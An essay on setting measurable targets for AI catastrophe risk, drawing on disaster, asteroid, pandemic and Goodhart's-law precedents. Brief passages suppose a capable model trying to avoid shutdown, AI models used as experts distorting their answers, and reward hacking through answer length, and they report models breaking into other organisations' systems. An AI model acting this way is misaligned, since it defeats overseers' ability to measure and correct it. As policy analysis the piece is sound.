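In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. Each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a network. If it breaks in, it has a 50 per cent chance of spreading through the network, and if it spreads, a 50 per cent chance of locking the files. The overall chance of success is therefore 5 per cent, so 100 of the 2,000 attacks are expected to succeed each year. If each successful attack causes $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

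Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, attempts to 25, the chance of breaking in to 32 per cent and the damage to $250,000. The overall chance of success becomes 8 per cent, and expected damage triples to $60 million, although no factor rises by more than 60 per cent. A hacking test would reveal only part of that change.

Murray and colleagues connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. Test scores feed into the factors, which feed into annual damage. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage that reflects both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

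### The cyber study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing emails from hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. It used two tests as indicators: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

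Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers.

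In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by hobbyists. Expected damage rose further when the simulation assumed a model that could complete every task in both tests. Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, with AI mainly bringing in more attackers in some and mainly helping them succeed in others.

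Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some very large losses and lowered the average. These two results are poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

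The ransomware scenario for small companies is the best check on the simulated experts, because human experts estimated it too. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps grow when quantities are multiplied together. If two quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 91 per cent too low. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

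The human estimates were also very uncertain. Their average damage lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. The range widened as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for a factor and gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which also rules out using them as a baseline for a target.

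The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Safeguards and better defences would lower the damage, while types of attack outside the nine scenarios would raise it. The late 2025 figures are also out of date, because at least one model has since completed a whole simulated network attack.

One reader of SaferAI's account doubted that splitting the risk into steps helps at all. He suspected that experts would do better if they were told about the new AI model and asked directly for the annual damage. They could then allow for effects that multiplying the steps leaves out, such as a surge in attacks once criminals find them profitable. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show which step to defend. It conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel the benefit, and it had not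 compared the two approaches. A step-by-step model is clearly better for choosing defences. But a target needs the total, and the reader may well be right that experts estimate it better directly, so researchers should collect both estimates and publish any large gap between them.

### What AI companies say they will accept

Even a good risk estimate has to be compared with a risk tolerance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 per cent and xAI with 13 per cent. The other nine companies scored below 10 per cent.

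No company stated both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, also without a probability. None of the companies documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

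Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, and they scored the companies against criteria derived from SaferAI's proposals. A company with a different approach could fairly dispute its percentage, though it would be harder to dispute that the probabilities are missing. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, and some may have stricter limits in private.

The Future of Life Institute published more recent grades in the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but these cover safety frameworks as a whole rather than risk tolerance alone.

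| Company | Risk tolerance score, 2025 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Below 10% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 16% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 22% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 13% | D+ | D |

Anthropic has the best framework grade in the table but one of the lowest tolerance scores, so a detailed safety policy can still leave out how much risk the company accepts. All five companies published or updated their frameworks before the July edition, but the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

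### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they will accept, but not to base release decisions on risk estimates alone. Under their proposal, a company would use its risk tolerance to help choose capability thresholds, such as a score on a hacking test that triggers stronger safeguards. It would then rely mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. A stated tolerance makes it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable all along, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

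They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this argument much more strongly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Writing mainly about military AI, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to democratic institutions, and have used an arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify weaker standards. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. Starr suggested that the upper limit for nuclear power should match the risks people normally accept in everyday life, about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. He proposed a far stricter design target of about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

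Khlaaf and Myers West are right that expertise in AI does not give anyone special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Their remedy works best when a model becomes part of a system that already has a risk limit. If an airline installed AI in its flight controls, the existing limit of one in a billion per flight hour could still apply. The remedy is less useful for a model that anyone can use for almost anything, because no existing limit covers every misuse. Governments would have to set a new limit, and they would still need an estimate of the risk to compare with it.

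In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually rely on a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or on a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. For extinction by AI they have neither, so they must rely on personal judgement, and nobody can score that judgement on an event that has never happened.

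In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions) put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 4 in 10,000 and 0.5 in 10,000 a year. If the target were a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the experts' figure would be about four times the limit and the superforecasters' about half of it, so whether governments had met the target would depend on which group was asked.

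Defenders of modelling can fairly reply that a company that releases an AI model has accepted some level of risk even if it never writes a number down, and that a written estimate lets others challenge its assumptions. Researchers can also test some steps of a risk model by experiment, for example by giving novices a hacking task with and without AI and comparing the results with experts' predictions. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well for ransomware, where attacks are frequent, but much less well for extinction, because no experiment covers the final steps.

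### Unsolved problems

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on how to improve these models. Several of its authors, including Murray, work on SaferAI's models, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

The most serious problem is that researchers have no AI catastrophes to check the models against, just as they have none to check leading indicators against. SaferAI has not yet tested even its cyber models against real incidents. Its starting estimates also depend on attacks without AI, which will become rarer.

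Most current risk models also assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. To account for these links, experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is correlated. Five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, so a more detailed model needs many more estimates and can be less reliable than a simple one.

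Incomplete coverage is a particular problem for targets. Researchers can model only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. With only a lower bound, a government could show that the risk exceeds its limit but could not show that it had met the target.

Using AI models as experts is partly circular, because they would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. Jackson and colleagues would still allow such estimates because human experts are scarce, but they want humans to oversee the process. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first risk models and outsiders to challenge them.

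Participants expected the field to need several models, as climate science does, instead of one official model. Two models' estimates of annual damage could differ by a factor of ten even if both predicted that better monitoring would reduce damage more than slower releases would. That shared ranking may matter more for choosing safeguards than an accurate estimate of total damage.

### A target or an aid to decisions

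Suppose a five-step model estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, and each step's estimate has a 95 per cent range from a third to three times its value. If the errors are independent, the total ranges from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 860. If the same optimism or pessimism affects every step, it ranges from about 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41. If governments halved or doubled the risk, the new value would still be well inside either range.

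Estimates of how the probability changes over time may be more reliable than estimates of the probability in any one year. If experts overestimate the probability of a step by the same factor in 2027 and 2030, the error cancels out when analysts calculate the percentage change. Model changes caused breaks in the NRC's precursor scores. To avoid such breaks, an AI authority would have to rerun earlier years with each new version of its model. Even then, the errors would not cancel out if a new generation of AI made attacks possible by a different route.

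For catastrophes, a modelled probability should therefore remain an aid to decisions. Governments can still state a tolerance, because they can choose how much risk to accept without being able to measure it. Companies can use a model to work out which capabilities would probably exceed the tolerance and which safeguards would reduce the risk most. Where the uncertainty is too large even for that, as it probably is for loss of control, Caputo and colleagues recommend describing specific scenarios and deciding in advance how to respond to each.

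Cybercrime is the best candidate for a modelled target because the losses recur every year. An authority could publish a forecast of ransomware damage for the next two years and later compare it with insurance claims and police reports. If several forecasts in a row came within a factor of two of those records, the authority would have good grounds for setting a target to halve the modelled damage. It would still need to publish actual losses alongside the modelled ones, since a company's safeguards might look effective in the model while criminals were using someone else's AI.

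## Targets for protective action and readiness

A health ministry can make sure that its hospitals have backups, even though it cannot control how many ransomware attacks hit them next year. Governments can therefore set targets for protective work without knowing how often catastrophes happen, but it is difficult to show that the work protects anyone.

### Strategies and warnings under Sendai

Targets E and G look like the Sendai Framework's clearest successes. According to UNDRR, 56 countries reported a national disaster risk reduction strategy in 2015 and 151 did by 2026. The number with a multi-hazard early warning system, which covers several dangers such as floods and heatwaves, rose from 55 to 128.

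But 62 of the 128 countries with warning systems rated the effectiveness of their own as limited to moderate, so at most 66 think they have a good one. These figures don't show how much that number has grown since 2015, because some of the 55 systems in place then were presumably weak too. The average coverage score in October 2025 was 0.54 out of 1, and 0.44 in the least developed countries.

A warning can fail at several points. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) explains that people have to receive it, understand it, trust it and act on it. Suppose that each step works for 80 per cent of the people who got through the one before:

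0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Only 41 per cent of people would be protected, although the country would count as having a system. If the government bought enough sirens to reach everyone, the share would rise to just 51 per cent.

National strategies for reducing disaster risk have a similar weakness. By March 2024, 27 of the least developed countries had one, according to UNDRR's *2025 Global Status of National Disaster Risk Reduction Strategies* (2025), but much of the disaster funding in these countries still went to response rather than prevention.

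For common hazards, officials can check whether protective measures reduce harm. Iraq began sending dust storm warnings by text message, apps and the media, and UNDRR credits them with contributing to a 20 per cent fall in emergency visits for breathing problems during storms. Iraq has enough dust storms to make that comparison, but an AI warning system built for a catastrophe would have no such record of past events.

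### A numerical target for asteroids

Asteroid detection is the closest precedent for a target on a catastrophe that is missing from modern loss records. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. An object that size could devastate a region. The law bases the percentage on "statistically predicted populations" (GovInfo), so Congress accepted from the start that the total number of objects would be an estimate.

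The estimate comes from a relative of the capture-recapture method for counting near misses. Harris (2014), in *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids*, explains that astronomers look at what share of the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue:

Completion ≈ known asteroids detected again ÷ all asteroids detected

Estimated total = asteroids in the catalogue ÷ completion

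If a survey detects 1,000 asteroids and 450 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 45 per cent complete. If it lists 11,373 asteroids, there would be about 25,300 in total.

As with near misses, the raw ratio is too optimistic when some cases are easier to find than others, and asteroids on some orbits are easier to see from Earth. Astronomers correct for this by simulating which orbits a telescope would miss. In *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, Harris and Chodas (2021) applied this method separately to four surveys and found no significant differences between the results, which is good evidence that it works.

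Size is harder to establish. Most telescopes measure brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look the same as a small shiny one. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, give the standard conversion:

Diameter in km = (1,329 ÷ √reflectivity) × 10^(−0.2 × magnitude)

Astronomers traditionally treat magnitude 22 as equivalent to 140 metres, which assumes that the asteroid reflects 14 per cent of the light that hits it. If it reflects 3 per cent, it is about 305 metres across. If it reflects 17 per cent, it is about 128 metres across, which is too small to count towards the target. At the same speed and density, the 305-metre asteroid would hit with more than 13 times the energy of the 128-metre one.

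This uncertainty affects the estimated share found. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 found and about 14,000 left to find. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses infrared data on reflectivity to estimate a total of 20,000, give or take 2,000.

| Estimated total | Share found | Still to find for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25,400 (NASA) | 45% | about 11,500 |
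| 22,000 | 52% | about 8,400 |
| 20,000 (Nesvorný and colleagues) | 57% | about 6,600 |
| 18,000 | 63% | about 4,800 |

The table keeps the number of asteroids found constant. In practice, that number would also change a little, because astronomers infer the size of most known asteroids from brightness too.

NASA missed the deadline on any of these estimates, and Congress formally recorded this in 2022. It would be much harder to establish that governments had missed a Sendai target to "substantially" increase something. But the precise target did not guarantee funding. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes how funding constraints delayed NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope built for this search, and raised its baseline cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Launch is now set for September 2027 at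 the earliest, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). The telescope should complete the task within 10 to 12 years of operation, or by about 2037 to 2039. Other surveys could bring that forward. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) predicts that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will find about 72 per cent of objects over 140 metres.

Counting all asteroid discoveries would have made progress look much better than it was. Grav and colleagues report that astronomers found 991 near-Earth asteroids in 2012 and 3,189 in 2022, but most of the increase came from small asteroids. The number bright enough to be relevant to the target rose only from 495 to 729, and it had barely grown since 2014. An AI authority that counted safety tests could also overstate progress if companies ran thousands of easy tests on models that nobody was worried about.

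The target is also clearly linked to risk. NASA reported an estimate that a complete catalogue would remove 99 per cent of the risk to people from undetected asteroids. Most asteroids are on safe orbits, so finding them is enough to rule them out as threats for a long time. If one were on course to hit Earth, someone would still have to deflect it. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no means of deflection is ready for use.

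AI lacks most of what makes this target work. Astronomers can count asteroids, and size is a reasonable guide to the damage each could do. AI has no unit of danger that works as well. The near-Earth asteroid population also changes slowly. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) notes that new objects join it over hundreds of thousands to millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, release new models every few months. Any country with a good telescope can check NASA's catalogue, but only a developer can see the models it keeps to itself.

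The counting method may still be useful on a small scale. If two teams separately search a model for jailbreaks and each finds 20, with five in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80, of which the teams have found 35. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, and it would no longer apply once the developer changed the model. But it would be more informative than a report that the developer had fixed 35 jailbreaks.

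### Health security scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic has been the one large test of whether readiness scores predict outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their preparation for epidemics. Its first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than Japan, South Korea or New Zealand, which had all scored lower.

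Early studies suggested this was part of a pattern. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index had more reported cases and deaths. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, responded.

Countries with high preparedness scores probably reported more COVID-19 deaths for reasons other than their preparation. They tend to have older populations, who are much more likely to die of the disease, and they are better at recording deaths. Markovic and colleagues (2022) attributed the result largely to age, misclassified deaths and the earlier arrival of the virus in these countries.

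Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for age and missing records by calculating a ratio for each country:

Comparative mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected for a population of that age

In an invented example, a country with an older population reports 3,000 deaths per million people. Its excess deaths and the number expected are also 3,000 per million, so its ratio of excess to expected deaths is 1. A country with a younger population reports 300 deaths per million, but its excess deaths are 1,500 and the number expected is 500, so its ratio is 3. The older country does better on the ratio despite reporting ten times as many deaths per million. Using this ratio and adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality.

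That result depended on excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and did not hold up with those of WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index. An earlier study by a larger collaboration, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, adjusted for age and other factors across 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of low infection rates.

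The early studies are therefore poor evidence that higher index scores went with worse outcomes, but nobody has firmly shown that they went with better ones. Trust is a plausible missing factor, since a plan for testing and isolation achieves little if people ignore it. Designers of an AI readiness score should state in advance which outcome the score should predict and how they will measure that outcome. Otherwise they will be choosing between measures, such as different death estimates, after they have seen the results.

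### An assessment of 24 countries

In November 2026, a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of how ready governments are for the risks of frontier AI. It covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on every indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D.

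Fixed rules determine a country's tier, rather than a points total. On incident reporting, a country reaches Tier A if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and published records since 2024 of officials handling a specific AI incident. A country with only a channel or a duty gets Tier B. The assessment treats Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Countries in Tier S or A, out of 24 |
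|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Disclosure and transparency | 10 |
| Sharing risk information and joint exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This figure is a poor measure of near-miss reporting, because neither Tier A nor Tier S requires it. In Tier S, an official response to an incident in a public database can take its place. All six countries could have reached the top two tiers without collecting any near misses, and a country in Tier B might collect them routinely. A near-miss target would need separately published data on whether each country collects them.

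The rules usefully distinguish passing a law from carrying it out, and anyone can check an answer against the cited document. But "No" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a government that acts in secret can get the same answer as one that does nothing. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one new regulation could change the answers for all three to "Yes". The researchers work mainly at Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed, though fixed rules leave less room for favouritism than expert opinion would.

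The World Internet Conference does not combine the indicators into a score or ranking, which is the better choice. An AI governance index from Fudan University in Shanghai covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. With equal weights, a country that scores 30 on responsibility and 90 on the other three dimensions averages 75, and so ranks above a country that scores 70 on all four. The index also counts the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That may be a fair measure of who benefits from AI, but these models are the easiest to strip of safeguards, so a higher score would not necessarily mean greater safety.

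### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies much more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, and a panel of outside experts graded the companies. The experts could consider how good a policy was, not just whether it existed. By the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had new or updated safety frameworks. Counting these would have shown progress at all five companies, but only Anthropic's and Meta's framework grades rose.

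The drawback is that a grade can change because the panel or its standards changed. To use the grades for a target, the institute would need to have the same experts regrade some unlabelled old evidence each year to see whether they had become stricter.

Comparing these grades with incidents has the same problem as the early COVID-19 studies. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest framework grades of the five in July, and their models broke into other organisations' systems. But both companies run demanding hacking tests on very capable models, and both searched their records and published what they found, so this does not show that better frameworks cause break-ins. A company that never searched its records would have no incidents to report, and possibly a lower grade.

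### What a drill can measure

In the month that the United States ranked first in the health security index, its health department circulated a draft report on Crimson Contagion, an exercise it had run that year with 12 states to rehearse a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise exposed confusion over who was in charge and how the country would obtain enough protective equipment. Both problems returned a few months later with COVID-19.

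A document check can establish that a plan exists. In a drill, people have to use it, and someone can time them.

| What a document check finds | What a drill could measure |
|---|---|
| The company has a procedure for shutting down an agent | Minutes until every copy of the agent has stopped |
| The regulator has a reporting channel | Hours until it receives a report it can use |
| Governments have exchanged emergency contacts | Share of contacts who answer at night |
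| The hospital has backups | Hours until staff can open patient records again |

After the Hugging Face breach, five days passed between the company's announcement and OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible. A regulator could measure this kind of delay by releasing a harmless agent on the network of a company that had agreed to take part, without warning the security staff. The regulator would then time how long the staff took to notice the agent, trace it to its operator and have it stopped.

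The World Internet Conference recommends learning from multinational health exercises, but its questions cover only whether exercises involving AI took place, so a country that failed badly would get the same credit as one that passed. A more useful indicator would be the share of faults found in one drill that officials had fixed by the next. The Crimson Contagion exercise achieved little because nobody solved the problems it found in time.

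Drills also have limits. If a company stops a harmless test agent within an hour in all 20 drills, its failure rate could still be as high as 15 per cent by the rule of three. Staff may behave differently when they suspect an exercise, and a capable model trying to avoid shutdown would be harder to stop than the test agent. Results are difficult to compare over time if drills become more realistic, because more realistic drills will produce more failures. A regulator could run one standard scenario every year to measure the trend, and a second that nobody has seen before to look for new weaknesses.

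## How people and AI models distort indicators

If a regulator runs the same shutdown drill every year, companies will rehearse for it. Their shutdown times will improve, partly because they have become better at stopping AI agents and partly because they know the drill in advance. After a few years, the regulator will not know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real emergency.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. The social scientist Donald Campbell described a similar problem. According to Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and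 the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. Campbell was concerned with people who manipulate indicators, but a measure can also fail when everyone is honest.

### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. In each, a regulator has a goal, such as safe AI, but can act only on a proxy for it, such as a test score.

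Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A high score is usually partly quality and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest. If both quality and error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

Expected true advantage = observed advantage × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose the true quality of developers' safeguards has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test's error also has a standard deviation of 4. If a developer scores 8 points above average, its safeguards are probably only about 4 points better than average.

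A developer can add to the problem by choosing which result to publish. If it runs an equally noisy test several times and reports only the best run, it gains on average:

| Runs | Average gain, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If each run has an error of 4 percentage points, safeguards that actually stop 80 per cent of attacks would appear to stop about 84.7 per cent in the best of five runs, even though they had not improved.

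*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, because an analyst can adjust for the expected luck. Whether this works depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed, but if they have a heavier tail than the goal, the highest scores can go with worse results.

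Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models whose true safety averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The test is perfect except for a bug that gives ten randomly chosen models a score of 100. Without the bug, the ten highest-scoring models would have averaged about 77. With it, the top ten are the models with false scores, and their true safety averages 50, the same as a random selection.

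Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure to improve a measure pushes it beyond the range in which people learned what it meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Raising an AI model's refusal rate for hacking requests from 60 to 95 per cent might reduce attacks. If a government then demanded 99.9 per cent, the developer might make the model refuse every question about software flaws. Hospital staff trying to fix a flaw would be refused too, so the higher rate would make hospitals less safe.

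Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it informative. Companies with long safety reports might tend to have good safeguards because a large safety team produces both. A law that required 200-page reports would make the reports longer without adding anyone to the teams. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that grades answers may learn to reward length, and the model will write longer answers that are no better.

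In adversarial Goodhart, people distort an indicator to serve their own goals. In a well-known story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If a government rewarded AI companies for every jailbreak they fixed, a company could release a poorly protected model and then collect rewards for fixing the easy jailbreaks.

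The mechanisms often occur together. For example, reporting the best of five runs exploits noise, and a developer that does so deliberately is also acting adversarially.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. For years most of them missed it. In 2002 the government made the target a key part of its "star ratings", which publicly named failing services and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. Three of 32 services met the target in 2000–2001, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–2005.

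Some of the reported improvement was false. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that an inspectorate found about a third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but in some of the corrected records it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply.

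*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how the inspectors tested for this. They fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. They also had to rule out innocent explanations, such as staff often rounding the times, which produced a spike at every whole minute in one service's records.

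An AI regulator could look for the same pattern, such as many reported scores just below a threshold and hardly any just above it. The regulator would need results from many individual test runs, because a company releases only a few frontier models a year, while an ambulance service answers thousands of calls.

Services could also meet the target without changing recorded times. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classed this way ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to fit the target, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. The measured response time ended when any vehicle arrived, even a motorbike that could not carry a patient. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had a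 further wait, not counted in the response time, for a vehicle that could take them.

A target may do the most damage in areas it does not cover. At one large English hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. An AI company under pressure to meet a target for safeguards against hacking could similarly move staff away from work on biological risks.

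### Injuries that went unrecorded

Rewarding companies for low injury rates can reduce injuries, but it can also lead people to hide them. The Shaw Group, a contractor at three US nuclear plants, collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on injury rates that its safety manager had falsified. A judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison in 2013. The trial evidence covered more than 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, 2013). Some workers testified that they had received proper treatment late or not at all.

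The contractor on a $1.7 billion project to build a section of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge used financial incentives for safety. It reported an injury rate about a quarter of the average for similar local projects. The California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006) found signs that 15 injuries and one illness might have been left out of the records, which listed 23 injuries. The state's safety regulator had not noticed because it had no procedure for checking employers' reports. It later investigated, cited the contractor over 13 injuries and fined it $5,790. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, 11 of those injuries dated from 2004, and including them doubled that year's injury rate.

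These cases prove that under-reporting happens where bonuses are at stake, but not that bonuses usually cause it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates. BP's Texas City refinery also rewarded them before its 2005 explosion. The GAO found only two studies of whether incentive programmes affected reporting. Neither found an effect, although experts suspected there was one.

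The evidence about punishment is stronger. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, injury reporting was 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined injured workers, but was unrelated to rewards. The survey cannot prove that discipline caused the lower reporting, since employers who punish injured workers may also discourage reports in other ways.

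For AI, the risk of distortion is greatest where a company both searches for its own incidents and suffers if it finds them. A company that cut its managers' bonuses for every unauthorised action by a model would give them a reason to search fewer transcripts.

### Benchmarks that stop measuring progress

AI companies used a coding test called SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half before OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. The test has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes automatic checks. OpenAI had also used such coding tests to help track dangerous capabilities.

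OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is flawed problems: engineers examined 138 that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them (about 82). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct fixes, for example because a fix did not use a function name that the problem never mentioned.

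The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. OpenAI tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or question details word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the question alone.

One of these two faults lowers scores and the other raises them. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so any further gains could have come largely from memorised answers. The independent research organisation Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

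Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on huge amounts of public code, which can include test material. Its effect on a target depends on what the test measures. If the test measures hacking skill, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The mistake is more serious on a test of safe behaviour, because the model looks safer than it is.

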